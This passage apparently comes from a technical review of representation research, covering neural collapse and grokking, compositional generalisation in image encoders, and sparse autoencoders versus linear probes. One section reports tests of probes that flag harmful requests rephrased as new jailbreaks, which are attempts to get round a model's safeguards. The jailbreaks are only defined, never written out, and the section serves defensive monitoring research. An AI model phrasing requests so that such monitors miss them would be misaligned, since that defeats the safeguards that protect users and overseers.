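where W is the matrix of output weights, h is the activation vector and the sum runs over the probabilities p that the network gives to the classes. Low values mean a flat solution.

To test more than timing, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that penalised clustering. The collapse measure rose for most of training, and the angles between class means moved away from an even spread. Accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 78%, the same as in ordinary training.

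This is good evidence that strong clustering is unnecessary, though only in a narrow setting. A term ten times stronger made training unstable, and one ten times weaker had almost no effect. When Han and colleagues added randomly shifted and mirrored images, accuracy rose to 94%, but the term no longer prevented collapse. The measure also sums over all pairs of classes, so a few pairs with similar means could raise it a lot while most classes remained well separated.

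They then rewarded networks for avoiding flat solutions. The table gives approximate accuracy on held-out data, and the last column gives the accuracy when they removed this reward partway through training. SST-5 is a set of film reviews that a model has to sort into five levels of approval.

| Network and data | Ordinary training | Against flatness throughout | Term removed partway |
|---|---|---|---|
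| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 60% | 78% |
| Image transformer, ImageNet-100 | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| TinyBERT, SST-5 | 44% | 38% | 44% |
| DistilGPT2, SST-5 | 45% | 37% | 45% |

All four networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly, so the term harmed generalisation in particular. The recovery is harder to interpret because, when Han and colleagues removed the term, they also raised the learning rate and added weight decay, either of which might have helped by itself.

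Other runs by Han and colleagues are evidence against calling flatness "necessary". With a weaker term on CIFAR-10, the solution stayed far from flat, but accuracy was only slightly below normal. The flatness measure can also change when accuracy does not. Doubling all the output weights and constants leaves every answer the same, because the highest score is still the highest, but for an example with two classes whose scores differ by 5, it lowers the measure by a factor of about 37. In the text, Han and colleagues write more cautiously that flatness is "potentially necessary".

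The theory behind the flatness measure also requires that inputs with similar activation vectors have the same label, and that the training examples be representative of new inputs within the layer. On modular arithmetic, the training examples became more representative only as the networks began to generalise. Flatness therefore explains only part of the delay, because it doesn't explain why the examples become representative when they do.

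### Whether the two papers conflict

The main results are compatible. Sakamoto and Sato's bound implies that low variance is enough for good accuracy if the class means are well placed, and Han and colleagues show that networks don't need strong clustering. High variance need not cause errors, because only scatter towards a decision boundary matters. In the modular addition network, for example, neuron activations varied among input pairs with the same sum, but the output weights filtered out most of that variation.

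Sakamoto and Sato also say that the findings agree, but for a different reason. Han and colleagues' measure depends on the distance between class means, which grows as a network fits its training data, so the measure could fall early even if the variance within classes shrinks late. This may well explain the timing on modular arithmetic, but it does not address the CIFAR-10 experiment. It is also hard to reconcile with Sakamoto and Sato's own image transformer, whose accuracy followed a ratio of this kind rather than the variance alone.

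The two groups still disagree about causes. Sakamoto and Sato attribute late generalisation to shrinking within-class variance. Han and colleagues see collapse as one route to flatness, and prove that a fully collapsed last layer becomes flat as its output weights grow. Deciding between these accounts would require changing the within-class variance, and as little else as possible, in a network that generalises late. Sakamoto and Sato changed it only through weight decay, and Han and colleagues discouraged clustering only on CIFAR-10, where generalisation was not delayed.

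More measurements of timing are unlikely to settle the matter, because several quantities change before accuracy does. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) use the network's output scores to compute a ratio comparing how well a training example's own class covers the area around it with how well the whole training set does. On modular arithmetic, the average ratio rose before accuracy on unseen pairs did. The ratio also remained informative in networks trained to avoid collapse.

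### From a complete table to other tasks

Late generalisation can occur without circles, and even without a neural network. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) describes how to produce it on images, text and molecules, and how to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it in models such as linear regression, which has no hidden layers. Changes in a hidden layer, including collapse, therefore cannot explain every case of delay, though they may explain some.

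Modular addition tests a simple form of compositional generalisation, because the unseen sums are new combinations of familiar numbers. But Nanda and colleagues chose the training pairs at random, and each number came first in about 34 of them. A harder test would leave out a whole block of the table, such as every pair in which both numbers are above 50. A number that never appeared in training would have no learned position on the circles.

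The circles also suit this task unusually well, because adding 1 to a number always turns it through the same angle. Few tasks have such a regular structure. An exact rule alone was not enough for the networks that Power and colleagues trained on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. These networks fitted the training data but did not generalise within the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

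## Image encoders tested on unseen combinations of concepts

Suppose a network has seen red squares, blue squares and red circles during training, but never a blue circle. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, the network can recognise a blue circle as both blue and a circle only if each of its activation vectors is the sum of one part for colour and one part for shape. The direction in which the vector moves when the colour changes must also be at right angles to the direction in which it moves when the shape changes.

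### Three requirements

Uselis and colleagues divide a classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into an activation vector, and a linear readout, which classifies the vector. Their "concepts" are variables, such as colour or shape, that each take one of several values. Six concepts with ten values each give a million combinations, so a training set will usually miss many of them.

CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, has this structure. A text encoder turns the phrase "a photo of a person" into a vector, which serves as the readout's weights for "person". The same weights have to detect the person in a common picture, such as a cat sitting on a person, and in a rare one, such as a person sitting on a cat.

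The theorem starts from three requirements:

- *Divisibility*: for every combination of values, some region of the activation space must produce that combination as the readout's answer.
- *Transferability*: a readout trained on any permitted set of combinations must classify all the other combinations correctly too.
- *Stability*: readouts trained on different permitted sets must give the same probabilities for every input.

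Any readout that transfers also satisfies divisibility, but Uselis and colleagues state divisibility separately because it limits how narrow the layer can be.

The theorem covers two-valued concepts and linear readouts trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It allows two rules for choosing training combinations from the 2ᵏ possible combinations of k concepts. The first permits any set containing one more than half of them. The second permits a starting combination plus the k combinations that differ from it in a single concept. For ten concepts, the first rule gives 513 combinations and the second gives 11. For two concepts, both give three of the four.

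If all three requirements hold, every activation vector is a sum of one part per concept, which Uselis and colleagues call linear factorisation. For colour and shape, this is

z(blue, circle) = u(blue) + u(circle),

and the difference u(blue) − u(red) is perpendicular to u(circle) − u(square). When a concept has more than two values, this structure leaves the angles between them free, so red, blue and green could lie along one line or at the corners of a triangle.

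### The fourth cell of a grid

If a layer represents colour and shape additively, the position of one combination can be calculated from the positions of the others. For example, a two-dimensional layer might place a red square at (0, 0), a blue square at (2, 0) and a red circle at (0, 2). Changing the square from red to blue adds (2, 0), so the same change should move the circle to (0, 2) + (2, 0) = (2, 2).

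A colour readout trained on the first three cells has one blue example and two red ones. Gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which here is the vertical line where the first number equals 1. The blue circle at (2, 2) falls on the blue side, so the readout classifies it correctly.

If the encoder instead puts the blue circle at (0.8, 2), the readout classifies it as red because 0.8 is less than 1. The vector still encodes the colour, since a threshold of 0.4 would classify all four cells correctly, but the three training cells give no reason to choose that threshold. The cross-condition score of Bernardi and colleagues would detect this problem, but an ordinary probe test would not.

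### Why the requirements force addition and right angles

The proof uses the fact that the widest-margin boundary crosses the shortest line between the two classes at its midpoint and at right angles. By convention, the nearest points on either side score +1 and −1.

When the blue circle is missing from the training set, the blue square is the only blue example, so it is the nearest blue point and scores exactly +1 for colour. Leaving out each cell in turn makes every cell the only example of its colour once. The stability requirement means that all these training sets give the same readout, so both blue cells score +1 for colour and both red cells score −1. Likewise, both circles score +1 for shape and both squares score −1.

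The shortest line from the blue square to the red examples ends a fraction λ of the way from the red square to the red circle, with λ = 0 if it ends at the red square. If the red circle is the missing cell instead, the shortest line from the blue examples to the red square starts a fraction γ of the way from the blue square to the blue circle. Because the colour readout is the same in both cases, the two lines have the same length and direction, so the shape score must change by the same amount along each. It rises by 2λ along the first line and falls by 2γ along the second, so λ and γ must both be zero.

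The shortest line therefore runs from the blue square to the red square, and by the same argument the corresponding line runs from the blue circle to the red circle. Colour and shape are additive in the sense that changing the colour adds the same vector whatever the shape. This vector is parallel to the weights of the colour readout. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour score, so it must move the activation vector at right angles to those weights, and therefore to the colour vector.

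Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse. If the vectors are additive and the concepts perpendicular, the vectors for two combinations of different colours are closest when only colour differs, because any difference in shape adds distance in a perpendicular direction. One such pair in the training set is enough to fix the colour boundary. For each concept, the combinations split into 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs that differ only in that concept, so a training set with more than half the combinations must contain both members of at least one pair.

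### At least one dimension per concept

Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts with two values each have eight combinations. A two-dimensional layer therefore cannot satisfy divisibility for three concepts. More generally, k flat boundaries cannot create 2ᵏ regions in fewer than k dimensions, so the layer's width d must be at least k. The number of values per concept does not change this minimum, because one coordinate can hold ten sizes in order.

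This limit is compatible with superposition because it applies to a linear readout that has to recognise every possible combination of values, whereas superposition relies on few features being active at once. A layer with 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 concepts that meet the readout's requirement.

In experiments on artificial concepts, Uselis and colleagues trained the activation vectors directly, without images or an encoder. Classifying each concept with 99% accuracy required close to k dimensions with cross-entropy, and typically about 2k with a loss that treats every value as a separate yes-or-no question.

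Most of these vectors were also close to additive, with an R² of at least 0.7. Training used every combination, or a sample of 100,000 when there were more, and the readouts were not tested on missing combinations. Fitting the training data can therefore produce approximately additive vectors, even when training does not reward handling new combinations.

### How much depends on stability

The word "requires" in the paper's title depends heavily on the stability requirement. Suppose the blue circle is at (1.5, 2), closer than before to where addition predicts, but still not there. Whichever three of the four cells are used for training, the widest-margin readouts for colour and shape classify the fourth correctly. A layer that is not additive can therefore still have perfect accuracy on unseen combinations.

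Only stability fails. The colour threshold is 1 when the blue circle is missing and 0.75 when the red square is missing, so a new image at (0.9, 1) is classified as red in the first case and blue in the second. This instability is a reasonable objection, but it is different from failing on new combinations.

The directions don't always have to be at right angles for the readout to be accurate either. In the first section, the directions for French and for questions are additive but have a cosine of 0.6. Because of this overlap, if the training set leaves out one of the four kinds of sentence, whether the readout for French classifies that kind correctly depends on which one is missing. It is right in two cases and wrong in the other two.

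Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest that future research should relax it. They argue that without stability, decision boundaries could pass arbitrarily close to the data, and retraining could divide the space quite differently. They give examples of layers where linear readouts classify every combination correctly even though an additive model explains as little as 32% of the variance.

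Identical probabilities also pose a technical difficulty, because cross-entropy keeps pushing the scores apart as long as training continues. The proof avoids this by fixing the scale so that the nearest points score +1 and −1. The theorem is probably best read as describing the ideal case, with real encoders needing only a rough version of the same structure.

### Tests on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

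Uselis and colleagues examined three families of existing encoders to see how close they come to the ideal. The families were CLIP; SigLIP, which is similar to CLIP but uses a different loss; and DINO, which learns from images without captions. The test images came from three collections built from known concepts. PUG-Animal places 68 animals against 64 backgrounds in three sizes and three textures, making 39,168 combinations. dSprites contains simple flat shapes, and MPI3D contains photographs of objects on a robot arm.

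For each concept, they trained a linear probe on 10% of the combinations and tested it on unseen combinations. They then estimated each value's contribution by averaging the vectors of all images with that value, such as all images of one animal. The factorisation score is the share of variance (R²) that sums of these contributions explain. Before calculating it, they kept only the directions that the probes use and rescaled them so that the vectors varied equally along each.

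The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for an untrained CLIP-style network. Every pretrained encoder beat the untrained one on the same image collection, and the ranges overlap only because they combine results from different collections. Uselis and colleagues analysed the errors of two encoders and found them spread over many directions, with no sign of a simple pattern that the sums had missed.

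A score near 0.5 could mean that all the concepts are roughly additive, or that some are almost perfectly additive and others are not. Uselis and colleagues constructed an example to justify the rescaling, in which a two-dimensional layer encodes one concept and carries no information about the other. The layer scores 0.99 before rescaling and still scores 0.56 afterwards, which is about as high as the pretrained encoders score.

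In the original activation space, the average absolute cosine between the directions of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 in the pretrained encoders and 0.32 in the untrained one. The average for pairs of values from the same concept was much higher, about 0.53 to 0.55, but subtracting the concept's mean from its values raises that figure. For a concept with only two values, the absolute cosine is always 1, because the subtraction leaves two opposite vectors.

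Average cosines of 0.09 to 0.12 are three to four times what chance would give in 768 dimensions, the width of several of these encoders, where random directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. Random directions would average 0.1 in about 64 dimensions, and 0.32, the untrained network's average, in about six. The untrained network's vectors may simply vary along very few directions. Training could then lower the cosines by spreading the vectors over more directions, without specifically arranging the concepts at right angles.

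In all three collections, encoders with higher factorisation scores were also more accurate on unseen combinations. The pattern held when the probes were trained on anything from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened on dSprites and MPI3D where accuracy was already close to perfect. It also appeared on PUG-Animal and on a set of adjective–noun images when CLIP-like models used captions as readouts instead of trained probes.

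### What the correlation leaves open

Part of the correlation might come from how Uselis and colleagues calculate the additivity score. They use only the directions that the probes read, and they measure accuracy with the same probes. A probe that isolates a concept well will classify accurately, and the part of the vector it reads will depend mostly on that concept, which likely makes that part more additive. An encoder's size or training data may also raise both additivity and accuracy. A stronger test would change how additive one encoder's vectors are, for example with an extra loss term, and measure whether accuracy on unseen combinations changes too.

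Accuracy here is also an average over separate classifiers. The dSprites test has six concepts, so if errors were independent, an average accuracy of 90% would mean that all six were right on about 53% of images.

The test is easier than "unseen combinations" suggests. The version of dSprites that Uselis and colleagues used has 180,000 combinations, of which 30,000 show a square in the right half of the image. A random 10% of all combinations includes about 3,000 of these, so the probes are trained on many squares on the right, though not with every size, colour and rotation. In contrast, each example in the theorem's smallest training sets differs from the starting combination in at most one concept, so no pair of changed values appears in training.

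The test combinations are new to the probes, but not necessarily to the encoder. The theorem assumes that the encoder stays fixed and only the readout is retrained. In practice, an encoder is trained once, on data that may or may not include the combination. PUG-Animal was released after the original CLIP models and contains many unnatural scenes, so earlier exposure is less likely, but it isn't controlled for. The theorem describes how an encoder should represent a blue circle, but it doesn't establish that an encoder trained without blue circles will represent them that way.

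### Disentangled networks that still fail

Earlier research on image generators addressed that second question. It used variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a code, and a decoder redraws the image from the code. A code is disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one property, such as size or horizontal position. The directions for different properties are then perpendicular, and they also line up with the individual numbers, which the theorem does not require.

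Many researchers expected disentangled codes to help models handle new combinations of concepts. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that early experiments gave this idea some support, but that later ones showed the results were not robust and did not extend to harder tests.

Some of that later evidence comes from *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, in which Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained several kinds of autoencoder on dSprites and on a set of coloured three-dimensional scenes. They used two main tests of recombination. For the easier one on dSprites, they divided each of the five properties into three ranges, giving 243 combinations. The one combination they left out of training was small ellipses in the bottom right corner at certain angles. All the networks could redraw these ellipses, whether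 or not their codes were disentangled.

In the harder test, the training images had no squares in the right half. The networks had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but they could not redraw a square on the right. More disentangled networks did no better, but they tended to draw the most similar shape they had seen in that position, while the less disentangled ones drew a blob.

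The decoder caused at least part of the failure. When Montero and colleagues removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true values of all the properties, it still failed to draw the missing combination.

The encoder can fail as well. A follow-up paper, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), trained networks to combine properties from two images, such as the shape from one and the position from the other. The resulting codes were highly disentangled on the training combinations, with scores typically above 0.95 out of 1. But when the encoder was shown an unseen combination, squares on the right side of the image, it gave them codes that overlapped with those of familiar images. In a similar test on the MPI3D dataset, the codes shifted less but varied more.

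### How both findings can be true

Uselis and colleagues prove that additive, perpendicular structure is sufficient for generalisation in their setting, so calling it necessary but not sufficient does not quite reconcile the two sets of results. The results differ because of what the structure covers and what the readout has to do.

The theorem requires the structure to hold for every combination, including those missing from training, but the 2022 experiments found it only on the training combinations. In the colour-and-shape grid, the encoder can place the first three cells perfectly, with the colour and shape changes at right angles, and still misplace the fourth, the blue circle, at (0.8, 2). A disentanglement score calculated from the first three cells would be perfect despite this error.

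The decoder fails for a different reason. It has to produce pixels that depend on shape and position together, whereas a linear readout can identify a square using the same weights wherever the square is. The converse theorem covers only linear readouts, so it does not guarantee that a decoder will produce the right image from a correct code.

The tests also differ in difficulty. Uselis and colleagues removed random combinations, which leaves training examples with nearly the same properties as the removed ones. This is much like the easier test that all the autoencoders passed, whereas the harder test removes a whole region of combinations. A network could do well on the easier kind of test by treating new images like similar familiar ones, and Montero and colleagues suspect that both kinds of autoencoder did this.

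We therefore cannot use the correlation between factorisation and accuracy to predict how an encoder will handle a region of combinations that its training never covered, though none of this makes the correlation wrong.

### Which combinations the training data contain

The missing combinations may also affect whether a network separates variables such as colour and shape in the first place. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that in one class of networks, this depends mainly on whether the data include cases where both variables are at their highest or lowest values together, and less on whether the variables are statistically independent.

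The theory predicts whether each neuron will represent one variable or a mixture of several. It concerns networks whose neurons cannot have negative activity and which keep activity and weights as small as possible. Artificial networks with ReLU neurons and weight decay are roughly similar.

Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0. A neuron that carries one of them needs a constant of 1 to keep its activity from going negative, and a constant adds its square to the energy used. Two separate neurons therefore add 1 + 1 = 2. A neuron that carries the sum of both variables needs a constant large enough to offset the lowest sum in the data. If both variables are sometimes −1 together, the lowest sum is −2, so the constant adds 4 and separate neurons use less energy. If the data lacks that combination and the lowest sum is −1, the constant adds only 1 and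 the single mixed neuron uses less energy.

The other corners matter in the same way for neurons that carry differences or negative sums. If the data include all the corners, separate neurons are optimal. In one of Dorrell and colleagues' examples, removing a single data point changed the best code from separate to mixed. In the basic theory, how often a corner occurs doesn't matter, because the network must reproduce every data point exactly. If small errors are allowed, the network ignores very rare points.

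Dorrell and colleagues also tested these predictions in nonlinear networks. In one task, a network took an image with a single lit pixel as input and output the pixel's region and its position within that region. The neurons became more mixed as the researchers removed more corner combinations from the training data. Removing the combinations along the diagonal did not cause mixing, and correlations that kept all the corners caused less mixing. An autoencoder trained on realistic images showed the same pattern.

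Tests of compositional generalisation usually withhold a combination of concepts, which removes a corner of the data. For example, a two-by-two grid of colour and shape might lack the blue circle. If the three remaining combinations are equally common, the condition that Dorrell and colleagues derive for separate neurons fails, and the most efficient code includes at least one neuron that responds to both colour and shape. Withholding a combination to test generalisation therefore also removes a reason to encode the variables separately. Training images with no squares in the right half leave a similar gap, although Dorrell and colleagues did not study the networks trained on them.

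However, mixed neurons don't necessarily prevent generalisation, because feature directions can be perpendicular even when every neuron is mixed, as in the earlier rotation example. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues is about these directions, not the neurons that Dorrell and colleagues' theory describes.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) shows an encoder placing unseen combinations of properties correctly without having given each property its own number. In the training images, the size of an object was correlated with the angle of view, and two numbers in the code each mixed the two properties. The encoder still gave sensible positions within the existing layout to combinations of size and angle that were absent from training, and the decoder could draw them. The published plots show only the networks with the best disentanglement scores, so they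 do not establish how common this is.

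## Reading concepts from language models on unfamiliar inputs

In the tests on image encoders, researchers trained a new readout and checked whether it recognised unseen combinations. People who use a probe or a sparse autoencoder to read concepts from a language model, for example to flag harmful requests, also need it to work on unfamiliar inputs. If the result is wrong, the readout may have missed a concept that the model recognised, or the model itself may have mishandled the input. Different experiments address these two failures.

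### A straight boundary that bends

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between linearly *represented* concepts, which add their own direction to the activation vector, and linearly *accessible* concepts, which a linear probe can read. If the feature directions are independent of one another, every linearly represented concept is also linearly accessible, but under superposition it may not be.

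Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores how formal, how technical and how humorous a text is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their directions are 120° apart, as in the triangle from the toy networks: (1, 0) for formal, (−0.5, 0.87) for technical and (−0.5, −0.87) for humorous. No text has more than two of these properties, and the training texts never combine formality with humour. The task is to detect texts whose formality is above 0.5.

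A probe with weights (1, 0.58) gives 1 for the formal direction, 0 for the technical one and −1 for the humorous one, so its output is a text's formality minus its humour. Formal texts in the training set have no humour, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies all the training texts correctly. But a mock-solemn speech with a formality of 0.8 and a humour of 0.6 has the activation vector (0.5, −0.52), so the probe outputs 0.2 and labels the speech informal. If all strengths are equally likely, the probe misses three quarters of the formal texts that are also humorous.

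In terms of the concepts, the boundary is the straight line where formality equals 0.5. In activation space, this line bends by 60° at the point (0.5, 0), so no linear probe can match it on both sides of the bend, and the training texts cover only one side.

### Solving for the active features of each input

A sparse autoencoder doesn't automatically avoid this problem. Its encoder's weights are fixed too, so a single ReLU latent for formality would still have a straight boundary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead use an algorithm called FISTA to search, separately for each input, for the few features that best explain its activation vector. FISTA minimises essentially the same loss that trains a sparse autoencoder, but it keeps the dictionary fixed and solves directly for the strengths of the features.

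The mock-solemn speech illustrates the search, without the sparsity penalty and a refinement that speeds it up. The first pass measures the vector along each direction, which gives 0.5 for formality, −0.7 for technicality and 0.2 for humour. Strengths cannot be negative, so technicality is set to 0. The second pass subtracts the vector these strengths would produce, measures the remainder in the same way and adds the results to the estimate, which raises formality to 0.6 and humour to 0.45. A third pass gives 0.725 and 0.5, and further passes approach the true values of 0.8 and 0.6. An encoder that used the same directions as its weights would stop after the first pass.

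Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the term "amortisation gap" for the accuracy lost by using a fixed encoder instead of searching for the features in each vector. They expect the gap to widen on new combinations of features, because an encoder learns which features occurred together in training, while the search uses only the vector and the dictionary.

### The encoder or the dictionary

The experiment used artificial activation vectors, each a sum of a few features represented by random directions. The label was whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. In training, the first feature occurred only with features from one half of the other features, and in testing only with features from the second half.

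With the correct dictionary, the search allowed about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size tested, from 50 to 10,000 features, so the problem is solvable. The search needed a width of about 2k ln(d/k), where k of the d features are active. The factor of 2 is the constant missing from the compressed-sensing formula given earlier, at least in these simulations.

The search still did well with up to 500 features when it also had to learn its dictionary, which it did by alternating between estimating strengths and adjusting directions. Its accuracy on new combinations was 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw vectors. With many more features, it was less accurate than the probe. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

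Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which part of the autoencoder was at fault by keeping its dictionary and replacing its encoder with the search. They measured recovery by matching latents to true features and averaging the correlations. The average was about 0.15 to 0.4 with either inference method, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for the search with its own dictionary. They conclude that the dictionary is the main obstacle, because no inference method can make up for wrong directions. They state this less firmly in an appendix, where they report consistent gains from replacing the encoder, with the largest gains on the new combinations.

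Top-k autoencoders were an exception at small sizes. With 100 features, their directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. With 5,000 features, they activated the right number of latents, but only 3% of those latents were correct.

The failures at large sizes may be partly due to a lack of data. Those experiments used 5,000 training examples with ten active features each, so with 10,000 features, each appeared only about five times. In the toy networks that Jermyn studied, learning began when each feature appeared about ten times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data from 100 to 100,000 examples, but only with 100 features. In that setting, 1,000 examples were enough for the search to learn a good dictionary, but sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probe at every amount of data.

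The test changes how often the first feature is active, as well as the combinations. The feature is active in every test example but only in some training examples, so a classifier trained on the lower frequency may lose accuracy for that reason too.

### Small differences on real language models

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how useful each method's output was for eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. They used one layer each of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

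| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation vectors | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Per-input search with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The search beat the autoencoder on all eight Gemma tasks, but its lead over raw activations is tiny. On Pythia, with 1,000 test texts per task, it is about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens.

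More importantly, the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues say that no public natural-language benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. The results show that the search is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, but not that it works better on unfamiliar combinations in a language model.

### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

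Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the readouts on language-model inputs that do differ from the training data. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on them. They reasoned that a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts might be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B.

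Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders would help a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever scores best on validation data. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner would have chosen the autoencoder on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance would have fallen slightly. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, adding autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement either. Wrong labels in the training data make validation scores unreliable, so for that case they compared a single autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, the usual kind of linear probe. The autoencoder probe again had no advantage.

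The distribution-shift experiments used eight tasks with 300 altered test examples each. Three tasks changed the language of the text, and three others altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The last two used existing, deliberately extreme versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment. Ordinary logistic regression on the raw activation vectors did better overall than the autoencoder probes.

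Kantamneni and colleagues then looked into why. One probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested in another language. Of its eight latents, one responded to mentions of living rooms and another to scientific equipment. The researchers had a language model rank the latents by relevance. Keeping only the top one raised the AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for one of the extreme test sets. With 300 examples, the first gain could be noise. In a third task, recognising politicians, they concluded that the probe needed all eight latents. Irrelevant latents therefore explain only some of the losses.

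In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that their results had looked more favourable to sparse autoencoders a few months earlier, but promising gains repeatedly vanished once they found a stronger baseline. For example, they found that ordinary probes could also reveal misleading patterns in a dataset.

### Harmful requests in new disguises

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, the Google DeepMind work mentioned earlier, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The unfamiliar test inputs contained new jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request to get round a model's safeguards. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, and probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse.

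In an online exchange about the report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether a dictionary is correct. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts, he said, might not give probes that generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those that encode gender from a classifier that should identify professions.

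Being able to read the latents matters most when the available labels cannot separate a concept from a misleading cue. If all the nurses in the training data are women and all the professors are men, the labels don't determine whether a probe should use gender or profession, but a person who can read the latents could choose. Marks concedes that his own example of this was easier than he had thought, because deleting gendered words from the text also works well.

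A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that the large gap suggests the autoencoder had not found the right concept. Either the model does not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or the autoencoder missed it.

Another participant pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A latent that matched the model's concept perfectly could then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. A better test of whether a latent captures the model's concept would be how well it predicts the model's behaviour, such as whether the model will refuse a request. The benchmark's concept is the one needed to block harmful requests, but explaining why the model complied requires the model's own concept.

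In *Position*, a 2026 reply, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results concern known concepts, and that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown ones. This fits most of the evidence above, since a probe needs labels, which means someone must already have named the concept. But accepting this view means giving up one of the original hopes for sparse autoencoders, that their latents would be reliable detectors.

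Barin-Pacela and colleagues regard the poor results under distribution shift as a predictable consequence of fixed encoders, but their account does not explain why ordinary probes did so well. If superposition bent the boundary for harmful intent as sharply as in the triangle, a linear probe should have failed on new jailbreaks too. One possible reason it didn't is that real layers have thousands of dimensions, so interference is typically small and the boundary may be nearly straight. Having labels may also have helped the probes more than their simpler form hurt them.

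### Predicting which combinations a model gets wrong

Like an outside observer, a language model's later layers have to use features that earlier layers stored in superposition. These layers are fixed after training, as a one-layer encoder is, but a deep model has many of them and could in principle decode much better. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that a trained network of 10 to 20 layers can match more than 100 passes of an iterative search. *Adversarial Concept Search* assumes that real models still decode imperfectly, and uses the overlap between concepts to predict where those models will fail.

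If later layers read a feature with slightly wrong weights, the resulting error is at most the size of the weight error multiplied by the length of the activation vector. Two features with directions of length 1 and a cosine of c, both active at strength 1, produce a vector of length √(2 + 2c). This length is 1.41 for perpendicular features and 1.90 for a cosine of 0.8, so the largest possible error is about a third higher in the second case.

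The paper's measure, compositional interference, covers all the directions in a combination. For each direction, it adds up the absolute cosines with the others and divides by the number of directions. The score is the largest result. If three concepts have pairwise cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the concept in the two larger pairs has the highest sum, 0.5, so the score is about 0.17. Because the measure uses absolute values, it rates opposing directions as just as risky as similar ones. But when two features are both positive, opposing directions make the vector shorter and this particular error smaller.

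The method computes the scores from examples of the individual concepts, without running the model on the combination. This makes it attractive for choosing test cases, since the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of concepts.

The researchers first trained small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language with commands such as "jump twice", and varied the share of possible commands used in training. They then tested three existing language models on two-step questions, such as what year the author of *1984* was born, using only questions where the model could answer each step on its own. Finally, they asked three models for facts in ten languages other than English, and compared the activation vector for the English question with a set of directions typical of text in the other language.

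To judge the predictions, they ranked examples from highest to lowest interference and calculated PR-AUC. Going down the ranking, one notes at each error what share of the examples so far were errors. PR-AUC is roughly the average of these shares. A random ranking scores about the model's overall error rate, which is the baseline. The table gives selected results, with the correlation between interference and a correct answer on individual examples.

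| Task and model | Baseline | PR-AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 12 dimensions, 4% of commands | 0.297 | 0.459 | −0.28 |
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.784 | 0.873 | −0.21 |
| Two-step questions, OLMo-7B | 0.786 | 0.836 | −0.15 |
| Two-step questions, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.603 | 0.699 | −0.21 |
| Facts in Dutch, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.219 | 0.419 | −0.29 |
| Facts in Chinese, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.587 | 0.650 | −0.08 |

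The predictions beat the baseline in all ten languages for Llama-3.2-3B, and in 19 of 20 cases for the two other models tested on facts. The exception was Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers suggest that this model may recall some facts directly in Chinese instead of through English, in which case the angle to the English question would be irrelevant.

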